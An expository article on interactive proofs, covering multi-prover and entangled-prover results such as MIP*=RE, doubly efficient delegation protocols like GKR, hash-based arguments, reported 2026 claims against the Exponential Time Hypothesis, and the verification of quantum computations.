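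### A limit on what any test can show

The same calculation finds the best message at each point, which is the branch with the highest count. A machine that can solve PSPACE problems can therefore act as the best possible prover, without being able to solve the halting problem. This machine passes any test the crowd sets at least as often as the visitor does, so passing cannot show that he can solve problems outside PSPACE.

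The crowd could ask him about a thousand programs, but it would still have to decide whether to believe him. If it can't tell right answers from wrong ones, its decision does not depend on whether he is right. More time would not help, because as long as the crowd always reaches a verdict after a finite number of steps, the tree of possible conversations is finite, and an ordinary computer can eventually search all of it.

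The visitor can still prove the weaker claim that he can solve every problem in PSPACE, since a halting device can solve those too. To find out who wins a game with a limit on moves, for example, he can ask the device whether a program halts if it plays through every possible game and stops only when White can force a win. He can therefore act as the honest prover in Shamir's protocol. A single prover can't establish more than this to a polynomial-time verifier.

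### What a deadline would add

The definition of an interactive proof doesn't limit the prover's time, and an ordinary computer would need a lot of it. If the messages in a conversation add up to 1,000 bits, there can be 2^1000 conversations, or about 10^301. A computer that examined a billion billion of them per second would need about 10^283 seconds. If the crowd demands every answer within a minute, this computer fails, while a visitor with an instant halting device passes.

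Passing the tests under a deadline is evidence that the visitor can answer PSPACE questions unusually fast, assuming the unproven conjecture that ordinary computers have no fast method for such questions. It doesn't show that the visitor can solve the halting problem, because a device that instantly solved PSPACE problems and nothing harder would also pass.

This argument assumes that the prover knows the verifier's program, including any facts stored in it. The crowd could instead keep some facts secret. Suppose it has run a collection of programs for a year and noted which ones stopped. A visitor might pick those out in a minute, but so could somebody with a much faster computer. The crowd can be sure that a program runs forever only if it has a proof, and a long enough search through all possible proofs would also find that proof.

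### Two planners in separate rooms

A detective who doubts that two suspects had dinner together can question them separately about what they ate and who paid. They may have agreed on a story, but neither knows what the other has been asked. If the detective could question only one suspect, that suspect could invent each detail to fit his earlier answers.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo are all feuding with one another and there are only two tables. Two planners falsely claim to have a plan that separates every feuding pair. The host puts the planners in separate rooms, picks a guest at random for each planner, and asks which table that guest will sit at. The planners' answers must match if they get the same guest and differ if they get different guests.

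A single planner who heard both questions could always pass by naming the same table when the guests are the same and different tables when they differ. Two separated planners can do no better than agree on one bad plan, such as Ann and Ben at table 1 and Cleo at table 2. This plan fails on two of the nine equally likely pairs of questions, those in which one planner is asked about Ann and the other about Ben. The planners therefore pass one round with probability 7/9, and twenty rounds with probability less than 1 per cent.

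Separating the planners helps because each planner's answer can depend only on the question that planner was asked. The host can therefore treat the answers as if they came from a plan fixed in advance.

### Plans too long to write down

This lets the verifier check a plan too long for anyone to read. Imagine 2^100 guests, with a short rule that determines who is feuding with whom. A full plan would have about 10^30 entries, but naming a guest takes only 100 bits. Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *MIP\*=RE* that the time needed to pick such a question and check the answers grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem.

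MIP is the class of problems for which several provers who cannot communicate with each other can prove any "yes" answer to a polynomial-time verifier. NEXP is like NP, except that the certificates may be exponentially long and checking them may take exponential time. In a paper published in 1991, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP.

Asking about random pairs of guests is not enough to prove this, because a plan with one bad pair among 2^100 guests would almost always pass. The provers therefore have to extend the plan to a polynomial, as arithmetisation does with a formula. The verifier then uses the sum-check protocol to test whether the plan breaks any rule. When counting solutions, the verifier can evaluate the polynomial itself at the end, but here the polynomial depends on the plan, so the verifier has to ask one of the provers for its values at a few random points. It also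 asks the other prover one of the same questions. That prover has not heard the rest of the conversation, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit an earlier lie.

The verifier also has to check that the answers come from a polynomial of low degree. It can ask one prover for the polynomial along a whole line and the other for the value at a single point on that line. For example, if the polynomial is x + y − 2xy modulo 101 and the line is y = 3, the first prover sends 3 − 5x. The second, asked about the point (5, 3), sends −22, which matches 3 − 5x at x = 5. A prover that makes up a polynomial for each line does not know which point the verifier will test. Fu, Yu and Zhao (2026), in *The Low-Individual-Degree Test Without the Diagonal-Lines Test Is Not Quantum-Sound*, credit Babai, Fortnow and Lund with the first proof that such a test works.

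NEXP contains EXPTIME, so two provers can convince the crowd that White wins a game of generalised chess with no limit on moves. Theorists have also proved that NEXP is larger than NP, so two provers can establish claims that have no short certificates. Theorists only conjecture that one prover can do the same. Two provers still cannot certify a halting device, because an ordinary computer can find their best strategy by trying every possible pair of answer tables.

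### Fixing the answers in writing

If each isolated prover gets only one question, it could write down its answer to every possible question beforehand. The verifier would then need only the two lists of answers and the ability to look up any entry. A probabilistically checkable proof is a written text of this kind, which the verifier tests by reading a few randomly chosen places. Asking a single prover what the text contains would not work as well, because the prover could make its answer to one question depend on the others.

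For problems in NEXP the text is exponentially long, but the same methods work on a smaller scale. According to the PCP theorem, proved in 1992, every problem in NP has proofs of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. The verifier always accepts a correct proof, and if the claim is false it rejects any text at least half the time. The prover has to encode the certificate so that a single bad pair in a seating plan causes errors throughout the text. The encoding uses low-degree polynomials, which is why the tests developed for MIP = NEXP became central to the PCP theorem.

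A verifier that doesn't have the text can again use two provers. It asks one for all the bits it wants to read and the other for just one of those bits, and rejects if they disagree on that bit.

### Provers who share entanglement

Provers who cannot exchange messages may still share entangled particles. Measurements on these particles give correlated results that no prior agreement could reproduce, although the provers cannot use them to send messages.

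The two planners can use entanglement in the test with Ann, Ben and Cleo. Each takes one of a pair of entangled photons and measures it with a polarising filter. The filter has three possible angles, 60 degrees apart, one for each guest. The planner says "table 1" if the photon passes through and "table 2" if it does not. If both planners get the same guest, their answers always match. If they get different guests, their answers differ three quarters of the time, compared with two thirds for a shared bad plan. Their chance of passing a round rises from 7/9 to 5/6, even though the plan they claim to have does not exist. In the CHSH game, the best-known example of this kind, entanglement raises the best chance of winning from 75 to about 85 per cent.

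Entanglement could therefore have made two-prover tests useless. But it also helps honest provers, and *RE-completeness of entangled constraint satisfaction problems* (2024) notes that this lets the verifier set harder tasks. Ito and Vidick showed in 2012 that entangled provers can still prove any true claim in NEXP to the verifier. Natarajan and Wright extended this in 2019 to problems whose certificates are doubly exponential in length.

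In 2020 Ji and colleagues proved that the class for entangled provers, MIP\*, equals RE. RE consists of the problems whose "yes" answers a computer can confirm in a finite time, however long. The halting problem belongs to it, because running a program until it stops confirms that it halts. Two entangled provers can therefore convince a polynomial-time verifier that a program halts. As *Halting Is Poly-Time Quantum Provable* (2020) points out, the verifier's time depends on the length of its input, not on how long the program runs.

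### How two provers can prove that a program halts

The proof uses a series of games, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each game, the verifier sends one question to each prover and decides from the answers whether the provers win. Ji and colleagues found a way to compress such a series, so that game n in the compressed series has the same effect as game 2^n in the original but takes the verifier exponentially less work. If the provers can win the original game with certainty, they can also win the compressed one with certainty, and if they can win the original at most half the time, the same is true of the compressed one.

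The verifier saves work by having the provers do part of its job. The provers generate their own long questions by measuring their shared entanglement, and the verifier sends only short questions to check that they measured correctly. It also avoids reading long answers by asking for a probabilistically checkable proof that it would have accepted them.

In game n for a given program, the verifier runs the program for n steps and accepts if it stops. Otherwise it plays the compressed version of game 2^n from the same series. (A standard construction in the theory of computation allows the series to refer to itself.) Game 1 leads to game 2, then to games 4, 16 and 65,536, and then to a game whose number has 19,729 digits. If the program stops within that number of steps, at most five compressions separate game 1 from a game that the provers win automatically, so they can win game 1 with certainty.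 A program that takes longer needs a few more compressions.

If the program never stops, there is always another game. Each game requires at least as much entanglement as the one after it, and these requirements grow without limit. Therefore, no finite amount of entanglement lets the provers win more than half the time.

### Why this does not certify the device

The provers in this protocol can run the program until it stops and then prepare their strategy, so they do not need a halting device. With one, they would know in advance whether the program ever stops, but they would still need the entanglement. Ji and colleagues also constructed games based on programs that stop after n steps. To win such a game more than half the time, the provers need a number of entangled particle pairs at least proportional to n.

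The protocol also covers only programs that stop. If a similar protocol existed for programs that run forever, a computer could solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. The computer would search for winning strategies in both protocols at once, trying more and more entanglement, until one search succeeded.

Suppose the visitor says that exactly 40 of 100 programs stop. With a partner, he can prove that each of the 40 stops, which shows that at least 40 do. Two ordinary provers could prove the same if they had run all 100 programs for a very long time and seen 40 stop. If the crowd trusted the visitor's figure, it could run the programs until 40 had stopped and conclude that the other 60 never would. But if the true number is 41, there is no limit to how long the crowd might have to wait to find out.

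### Proving that a program runs forever

The result reverses under a different mathematical model of entanglement. In the model used so far, each prover measures its own system, and a shared state links the two systems. In the commuting-operator model, both provers measure one common system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements doesn't matter. The two models allow the same strategies for finite systems, but the commuting-operator model also allows infinite systems that finite ones cannot approximate.

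*MIPco=coRE* (Lin, 2025) proves that provers who share this more general kind of entanglement can prove "yes" answers for exactly the problems in coRE, whose "no" answers a computer can confirm in finite time. Whether a program runs forever is such a problem, because a computer can confirm a "no" by running the program until it stops. Two such provers can therefore convince a verifier that a program runs forever, but not, in general, that one stops. Ji and colleagues had suggested in 2020 that MIPco might equal coRE. *On the complexity of zero gap MIP\** (2020) remarks that this would give a pleasing symmetry, although "co" stands for "commuting" in MIPco and "complement" in coRE.

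The two results are opposite because a computer can bound the provers' best chance of winning from below in one model and from above in the other. In the ordinary model, it tries one strategy after another, which gives better and better lower bounds, so it can eventually confirm that a game is winnable. In the commuting-operator model, a known series of calculations gives better and better upper bounds, so the computer can eventually confirm that a game is not winnable. Lin showed that the compression method also works in this model, which gives the other half of the theorem.

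The visitor cannot combine the two theorems to get proof of both kinds of answer, because whichever model is right, the provers can reliably prove only one of the device's two answers. If real provers could use every commuting-operator strategy, they could pass the halting test for some programs that never halt, since otherwise the test would work in the commuting-operator model, which Lin's theorem rules out. If they are limited to the ordinary model, they will fail the test for running forever on some programs that do run forever.

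There is a game that provers can win with certainty in the commuting-operator model but less than half the time in the ordinary one, so in principle an experiment could compare the models. Ji and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that this game needs at most 10^20 different questions and answers. Lin considers such numbers impractical. Lin also proved that no algorithm can tell in general whether a given game separates the two models.

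The same game answers Boris Tsirelson's question about whether the models agree. It also refutes Connes's 1976 embedding conjecture about infinite-dimensional algebras.

### Who has checked the proof

The original proof of MIP\* = RE relied on an earlier, incorrect analysis of the low-degree test. The test is harder to analyse when the provers share entanglement, because the measurements for different questions may be incompatible, so the answers need not come from a single polynomial. Ji and colleagues found the mistake themselves and repaired their proof in 2020 with a new analysis of a slightly weaker test.

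The new test checks points against lines parallel to the axes, asks both provers about the same point, and compares points along diagonal lines. Fu and colleagues showed in 2026 that the diagonal part cannot simply be dropped. For polynomials in two variables modulo any odd prime, they constructed an entangled strategy that always passes the other two parts, even though its answers disagree with any fixed function at least once in 54 questions on average.

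When *Communications of the ACM* published an overview by Ji, Natarajan and colleagues (2021), *MIP\* = RE*, the editors noted that the full paper was still under review. The strongest check so far has come from proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a formal proof. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\*=RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) formalised the new analysis in one such program, Lean. AI agents under human supervision wrote all 126,367 lines in 63 days. The work uncovered several wrong error bounds and two conditions in the published theorem that needed correcting, but the corrected theorem still holds, with a better final bound.

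Thomas Vidick, who co-wrote MIP\* = RE, has since used this library to complete a formal proof of the whole theorem. Ji and colleagues report that it departs from the written proof in minor ways, such as using a more general theorem about repeated games.

Lean cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. In the project by Lu and colleagues, Lean accepted an early version of one lemma even though an object unrelated to the intended measurement satisfied it. An author of the original analysis therefore compared the final statements with the published mathematics. An undetected logical gap now seems unlikely, and the remaining risk is mainly in the definitions.

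### Keeping the provers apart

All the theorems about multiple provers assume that the provers cannot communicate, but the verifier cannot confirm this from their answers. Two planners with a hidden radio can act as a single prover and pass the seating test every time without a real plan. Honest planners with a real plan also pass every time, so the host cannot tell the two pairs apart.

The host can search the rooms and shield them, but that only blocks the channels it has thought of. Distance gives a stronger guarantee, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose the planners are 3,000 kilometres apart, and the host's assistants question them at the same moment. If both answer within ten milliseconds, neither planner's answer can depend on the question put to the other. The host still has to trust the assistants and their clocks.

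This deadline conflicts with the assumption that provers have unlimited time. They must do the long computation beforehand and only look up the answers during the test. Giving them one second to answer would require a distance of 300,000 kilometres, most of the way to the Moon.

Written proofs avoid this difficulty. The verifier only has to make sure the text was complete before it chose which places to read, and it can do that by storing the text. This is practical for problems in NP, but no one could store the exponentially long texts for NEXP.

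Distance also keeps entangled provers from communicating, since entanglement does not carry messages. But honest provers showing that a program halts may need more entangled particles the longer it runs, and they must finish their measurements before light could travel between them. Programs that run longer may therefore require the provers to be farther apart.

In the commuting-operator model, the provers share a single system, and isolation means only that the order of their measurements makes no difference. Ji and colleagues call this arguably the least that quantum mechanics requires for neither prover to influence the other. The verifier would again have to rely on distance and the speed of light to isolate the provers.

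If the provers are computer programs, a verifier that controls the hardware can run them on unconnected machines. It can also use a single program and restart it from a saved state before the second question, so that the second answer cannot depend on the first.

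## Delegated computation: when the prover must be efficient too

Shamir's theorem does not guarantee that a real machine can finish the prover's work. The honest prover in the classical protocol may need an astronomical amount of time even when the claim is easy to compute. According to Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, that prover needs at least 2^(c·M·log M) steps, for some constant c, to prove the output of a program with M bits of memory. A program with 30 bits of memory that halts does so within 2^30 steps, or about a billion, which takes about a second. If c is 1, proving its output takes at least 10^44 steps.

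### How much power a prover needs

For some claims, such as those about matching graphs or quantified formulas, the prover only needs the power to solve the problem in question. For example, a prover that can tell whether formulas have solutions can also prove that a given formula has one. It checks whether there is a solution with x1 true, sets x1 to true if so and false otherwise, and then does the same for x2. After n checks, one for each variable, it has a solution to show the verifier.

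Proving that a formula has no solution seems to take much more computing power. The sum-check protocol uses a prover that can count solutions, which by Toda's theorem is at least as hard as everything in the polynomial hierarchy. The prover needs this power even though it knows that the count is 0. For example, the formula "x and not x" has no solution, and its polynomial x(1 − x) is 0 when x is 0 or 1. But if the verifier picks 5 for x, the prover must defend the value −20, and it cannot work out that number just from knowing that there are no solutions.

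Nobody knows whether a much weaker prover would be enough, such as an ordinary computer with a device that only decides whether formulas have solutions. If it were, programmers could build checkers for NP-complete problems, because a checker could run the prover's part itself, using the program under test in place of the device. Feigenbaum and Fortnow left open whether such checkers exist.

### Provers without magic

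In *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) studied claims that an ordinary computer can settle. The title uses the Harry Potter word for people without magic because the honest prover has only ordinary computing power. They wanted this prover to run in polynomial time and the verifier to do far less work than the computation itself. Researchers now call such a protocol doubly efficient. Soundness must still hold against every prover, including one with unlimited power.

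The verifier could do the computation itself, so the protocol is useful only if it saves the verifier time. One example is SETI@home, which sent volunteers radio recordings to search for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. A dishonest volunteer could skip the search and report that a recording contains nothing. The organisers could repeat every search, but then they would not need volunteers. The suggested approach on BOINC, the platform behind such projects, was to give each task to several volunteers and assume that most of them answer correctly. A doubly efficient proof would let the organisers check each answer without that assumption.

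### From the output down to the input

The protocol, usually called GKR after its authors' initials, works on circuits. A circuit is a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. The gates form layers, with the input at the bottom, and each layer uses only the results of the layer below it. The size S is the number of gates, and the depth D is the number of layers. All the gates in a layer can work at the same time, so D measures how long the computation takes with unlimited processors.

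A small circuit computes 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 from the inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5. Its lower layer has two multiplication gates, with results 6 and 20, and its top layer adds these to get 26. If the multiplication gates are numbered 0 and 1, the line 6 + 14X gives the result of gate 0 at X = 0 and of gate 1 at X = 1. Similarly, 2 + 2X + Y gives the four inputs, where X is the number of the gate that uses the input, and Y is 0 for the gate's first input and 1 for its second. The verifier knows the inputs but does not compute any gate. All arithmetic is again modulo 101.

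1. The prover claims that the output is 26 and sends the line 6 + 14X. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 26. It picks a random number, say 5, and gets 76. The new claim is that the line for the lower layer has the value 76 at 5.
2. The value of any line at 5 is −4 times its value at 0 plus 5 times its value at 1. The claim is therefore that −4 × (2 × 3) + 5 × (4 × 5) = 76, which is a sum over the two gates, written in terms of the inputs. The parties use sum-check on it. The prover sends the polynomial (9X − 4)(2 + 2X)(3 + 2X), multiplied out to 36X³ + 74X² + 14X − 24. Its values at 0 and 1 are −24 and 100, which add up to 76. The verifier picks 3 and gets 1,656, which is 40 modulo 101.
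3. To check the 40, the verifier needs the input polynomial at two points, where X is 3 and Y is 0 or 1. The prover sends the line through them, 8 + Y. The verifier works out 9·3 − 4 = 23 and checks that 23 × 8 × 9 is 40 modulo 101. It then picks 2 for Y and gets 10, which leaves a single claim, that the input polynomial has the value 10 at (3, 2).
4. The verifier computes 2 + 2·3 + 2 = 10 from the input and accepts.

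A prover that claims 27 has to send a false line in the first step, such as 6 + 15X. At 5 this gives 81 instead of the true value, 76, so the prover must then defend a false claim about the next layer. This continues down to the input, where the verifier finds the error. The polynomials have degrees 1, 3 and 1, so, as in sum-check, the verifier accepts the false claim with probability at most 5/101.

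In a deeper circuit, the parties repeat the second and third steps for every layer. The honest prover evaluates the circuit once and then makes claims about one layer at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues explain that in earlier protocols the prover turned the entire computation into a single algebraic expression, so it needed more than polynomial time even for the simplest computations.

In the small circuit, it is easy to see which inputs each gate uses. In general, a gate may use any two gates in the layer below, so the sum runs over all pairs of gates in that layer. Each term contains a wiring polynomial, which is 1 if the pair feeds the gate and 0 if it does not. The verifier has to evaluate this polynomial at a random point, but it has no time to read the whole circuit. If the wiring follows a simple rule, the verifier can use that rule to compute the value. If a program with very little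 memory could generate the circuit, the verifier asks the prover for the value and a proof of it using the same protocol.

For a circuit with no pattern, the verifier can do this work before it receives the input, because the points depend only on its own coin tosses. This takes at least as long as reading the circuit, and the verifier can use the results for only one conversation, because a prover that has already seen the coin tosses could use them to cheat on a second input.

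### A billion gates in thirty layers

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the honest prover runs in time polynomial in the circuit size S. The verifier runs in time (n + D) times a power of log S, where n is the input length and D is the circuit depth. The total length of the messages is D times a power of log S.

For a circuit with S = 2^30 gates (about a billion) and D = 30 layers, 30 bits are enough to identify a gate within its layer. A pair of gates therefore takes 60 bits, and the sum-check for one layer takes 60 rounds, or 1,800 rounds for all 30 layers. If the parties use polynomials of the lowest possible degree, the prover sends three numbers in each round, plus 31 per layer to merge two claims into one. The total is 6,330 numbers, or about 100 kilobytes with a 128-bit prime. The chance of error is at most 4,500 in 2^128, which is below 1 in 10^34.

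The verifier must also evaluate the input polynomial at one point, which takes a few operations for each number in the input. With a million inputs and simple wiring, it does a few million operations instead of a billion. With half a billion inputs, it saves very little, since any verifier has to read the input.

The saving also depends on the circuit's depth. If every gate needs the result of the one before it, a billion gates make a billion layers, and the verifier would do more work than the computation takes. The protocol suits a search of radio recordings, because many computers can search different stretches at once, but it doesn't suit a long simulation in which each step needs the result of the previous one.

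### Long computations in a small memory

Other protocols handle long sequential computations that use little memory. Suppose a program runs for a million steps. The prover sends a snapshot of the memory after every thousandth step, which splits its claim about the result into a thousand smaller claims, each covering a thousand steps. If the result is wrong, at least one of these smaller claims is false. But if only one is false, a verifier that checks a few at random will probably miss it.

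The protocols therefore need batching, a way to check many claims together with much less work than checking each one separately. In Chen and colleagues' version, the prover must show that k computations are correct. Snapshots of these computations form a table, with one row each. The prover sends a checksum of the table, designed so that any two different tables with the same checksum differ in more than 2d rows, for some chosen number d. We can compare this table with the true one, which comes from running every computation honestly from its starting state.

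Among the true table and the tables that differ from it in at most d rows, at most one fits the checksum. If none fits, any table that does fit differs from the true one in more than d rows. If one fits, the checksum has committed the prover to it, and if one of the k results is wrong, that table contains a false claim about a shorter stretch of computation. The parties run the whole protocol again on the shorter stretches, which produces a test that this table almost certainly fails. In both cases, every table that passes all the tests differs from the true one in more than d rows, so the verifier can catch the lie by examining about k/d random rows. The parties repeat this until the remaining claims are few or short enough to check with GKR.

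Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum obtained the first such result in 2016. Their honest prover takes time polynomial in T, the number of steps, and their verifier takes time polynomial in n, as long as the program uses a polynomial amount of memory and T is at most n to the power (log n)^δ, for some small constant δ. *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (Berger, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) raised the exponent to about √(log n / log log n), and Chen and colleagues raised it to about log n in June 2026. For an input of a million bits, ignoring constants, the 2026 result increases the exponent from about 2 to about 20.

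The 2026 protocol also works for larger T, but the verifier's time then grows with 2^√(log T). If n is 1,024 and T is n^10, or 2^100, this quantity is 2^10, which equals n. If T is 2^10,000, it is 2^100, which is too many steps for the verifier. Programs in PSPACE can run that long, so a doubly efficient version of Shamir's theorem remains an open problem. Even 2^100 steps are far too many for a real prover. "Efficient" here only means that the time to prove the result is at most polynomial in the time to compute it.

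### Committing to a proof by hashing it

Verification takes much less work if soundness only has to hold against provers with limited computing power. A protocol with this weaker guarantee is called an argument, and its soundness is called computational. The protocols so far have statistical soundness, which holds against any prover.

Joe Kilian's 1992 argument starts from a probabilistically checkable proof. If the verifier stored the proof, the prover could not change it during the test, but here the proof is longer than the computation. Kilian instead left the proof with the prover and made the prover commit to it.

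A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long, and nobody knows how to find two texts with the same fingerprint. The prover divides the proof into blocks and hashes each one. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint is left, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier replies with the places it wants to read. For each place, the prover sends the block and the neighbouring fingerprint from each round of pairing. The verifier uses these to recompute the final fingerprint and compares it with the one it received. With a trillion blocks, each place requires 40 fingerprints, or 1,280 bytes, so two hundred places require about 256 kilobytes.

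Texts with the same fingerprint must exist, because there are more texts than fingerprints. A prover with unlimited power could find two, wait for the verifier's questions, and then reveal whichever text gives the better answer. The simplest search compares the fingerprints of many texts until two match. For 256-bit fingerprints, this takes about 2^128 texts, because any two of them may match, just as a few dozen guests are likely to include two who share a birthday. No existing computer comes close to that, but nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible.

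In return, Kilian's argument covers every problem in NP, whatever the depth of the computation. According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the verifier's time is roughly proportional to the input's length, and the number of messages is fixed. *How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), gives both statistically sound and computationally sound protocols for computations that consult human judgement. It shows the same trade-off, since the verifier's work grows with the depth of the circuit only in the statistically sound protocols.

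Silvio Micali removed the need for conversation by having the prover compute the verifier's questions from a hash of its own commitment. The prover can then write out the whole proof for anyone to check later. But a dishonest prover can change its false proof slightly, see which questions result, and try again in private until it can answer them. If a false proof has a 1 in 2^40 chance of passing, a live verifier will almost never accept it, but a computer that makes a billion attempts per second needs about 18 minutes to find a version that passes. Practical systems therefore aim for something like 1 in 2^128.

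Micali's security proof also treats the hash function as truly random, which no real function is. Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2008 that later work had made it highly questionable whether any real function could replace the random one in general.

### Where arguments are in use

Arguments like Micali's are called SNARGs, short for "succinct non-interactive arguments". Their best-known use is in blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers copy and check. Zerocash, a 2014 design for anonymous payments that became the currency Zcash, lets a payer prove that a payment is valid without revealing the amount or the parties. Other systems carry out thousands of transactions on one machine and publish a short proof that the new balances are right, so the other machines need not repeat the work.

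Proving still takes much more computation than checking. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) timed Flock, a recent system that proves the results of the BLAKE3 hash function. Its prover took 19.8 seconds on one processor core for about a million applications of the function's basic step.

Guan and colleagues doubt that such systems are a prudent choice for supervising AI. Some of these systems assume only that nobody can find two texts with the same fingerprint, while others rely on bolder assumptions to run faster. Guan and colleagues think AI is putting all such assumptions under more scrutiny, and give a recent example.

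### The claims about the Exponential Time Hypothesis

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula whose clauses each join at most three variables with "or" has a solution. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, for some fixed c above 0. This conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), is stronger than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers use it to show that other problems have no fast algorithms.

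On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a paper titled *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* a few hours later. Both companies credit internal AI models, which they say found the results on 16 October. OpenAI's claim is stronger in one respect, because its algorithm counts the solutions exactly and needs only polynomial memory, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, which relays a report by The Verge.

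Both papers come with proofs in Lean, the proof-checking program. The Czech site Root.cz, in *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času*, reports that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than its paper but still refutes the hypothesis. According to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider expects the proof to survive review but says people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims.

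Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams are leading an independent review of OpenAI's proof. They have asked people not to treat their involvement as a certification, according to *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* on the Colombian site Enter.co. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) already treat the Exponential Time Hypothesis as false and work out what can replace it. Eurasia Review was more careful, and its December 2026 article *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described both results as claims.

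If the claims hold, the gain is very small. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, a paper of October 2026, gives a running time of 2^(n·log log n / √(log n)), up to a constant factor in the exponent. If that constant is 1, the exponent is 0.97n for a million variables and still 0.16n for 2^6000 variables. The paper estimates that no algorithm of this type beats the best earlier ones on general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6000 variables, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe.

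The claims do not affect protocols with statistical soundness, such as sum-check, GKR and those for small memory, because these do not assume that any problem is hard. The claims also leave P ≠ NP open, because the new algorithms take far more than polynomial time.

OpenAI's algorithm would let a verifier working alone count the solutions of any long enough formula whose clauses have a fixed maximum length, in less time than it needs to check the written proof of about 2^(n/2) steps described earlier. The host's seating problem would become easier in the same theoretical sense, because four bits name a guest's table and every rule concerns at most two guests, so its clauses also have a fixed maximum length. The improvement does not extend to everything in NP. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several problems to which it does not seem to apply, most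 of which ask for a connected set of points.

Hash-based arguments appear to be safe. The search for two texts with the same fingerprint can be written as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula needs many thousands of variables, one for every intermediate bit of the calculation. Even an algorithm that took only 2^(n/100) steps for n variables would need 2^128 steps for 12,800 variables, no fewer than the simple search. Kilian's assumption also survives in theory, because it excludes only attacks whose exponent is a small enough power of the fingerprint's length, such as its square root. The new algorithms do not save that much, and Brunner and colleagues consider it plausible that no 3-SAT algorithm runs in 2^(n^0.99) steps.

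The security of arguments based on elliptic curves, including the one in Zerocash, is less certain. These arguments assume that it is hard to find how many times somebody has added a point on such a curve to itself. Williams asked OpenAI early on whether its result threatened encryption, and the company was reasonably confident that the result did not, as Tamindir reports from TechCrunch. Two days after the announcement, Akshima, Bacho and colleagues posted a preprint with a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem, which Guan and colleagues describe as depending on the ETH claims. A subexponential bound alone does not show that the algorithm is faster at the sizes in use. If it were, a dishonest prover could forge proofs in these systems. Flock would not be affected because it relies on hashing.

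## Quantum computers checked by ordinary computers

A customer who owns only ordinary computers may want to check a company's claim that its quantum computer does calculations no ordinary computer can do. If the machine finds the factors of a 600-digit number, the customer can multiply them and compare the product with the original number. Correct factors would be impressive evidence, because Peter Shor found a fast quantum method for factoring in 1994 and nobody has published a comparably fast one for ordinary computers. But few quantum calculations have answers that are this easy to check. A simulation of a large molecule, for example, might produce a single number that the customer can't check by multiplying.

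Factoring is also too hard for existing quantum computers. Hangleiter (2026), in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, estimates that breaking real codes would take low thousands of error-corrected qubits and billions of operations. Current processors can perform thousands of operations on low hundreds of noisy qubits.

### Why Shamir's theorem does not settle the matter

A qubit is the quantum version of a bit. The state of n qubits is a list of 2^n numbers called amplitudes, one for each string of n bits. Measuring the qubits produces one of these strings, with a probability equal to the square of its amplitude's size, and destroys the rest of the list. For 500 qubits, the list has more entries than the estimated number of particles in the universe (Aharonov and Vazirani, 2012, *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*).

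Amplitudes can be negative, so they can cancel. The Hadamard gate, a basic quantum operation, turns a 0 into an equal combination of 0 and 1, with amplitudes 1/√2 and 1/√2. It turns a 1 into the same combination, except that the second amplitude is −1/√2. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through this gate twice. Two paths lead to 0, one through each intermediate value, and each contributes 1/2. The two paths to 1 contribute 1/2 and −1/2, which cancel, so the final measurement always gives 0.

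In a longer circuit, every amplitude is a sum over paths like these. A thousand Hadamard gates can create 2^1000 paths, but an ordinary computer can go through them one at a time and store only a running total. BQP, the class of problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with a small chance of error, therefore lies inside PSPACE. By Shamir's theorem, every problem in BQP has an interactive proof with an ordinary verifier. Because the amplitudes are sums, the sum-check protocol is enough to check them.

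The honest prover has to know such sums exactly, but a quantum computer outputs only one string per run, not its amplitudes. A string with probability 1 in 2^50 turns up about once in 10^15 runs. Computing the sums exactly is as hard as counting the solutions of a formula, which theorists do not expect quantum computers to be able to do. The proof exists, but a quantum computer probably can't produce it. In 2012 Aharonov and Vazirani called it a major open question whether a prover with only a quantum computer could convince a purely classical verifier.

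### Lending the verifier three qubits

Dorit Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or and Elad Eban had found a partial answer in *Interactive Proofs For Quantum Computations* (2008), for a verifier with a tiny quantum device. Their first protocol grew out of a storage problem. Suppose the verifier wants to leave a qubit with a company it doesn't trust. It can't check the returned qubit by measuring it, because measuring would destroy the state. Instead, it adds a check qubit set to 0, applies a secret random operation to the pair, and sends both. When the pair comes back, it undoes the operation and measures only the check qubit. The company doesn't know the operation, so almost anything it does to the pair disturbs the check qubit, and the measurement reveals the change about half the time. With ten check qubits, a change goes undetected about one time in a thousand.

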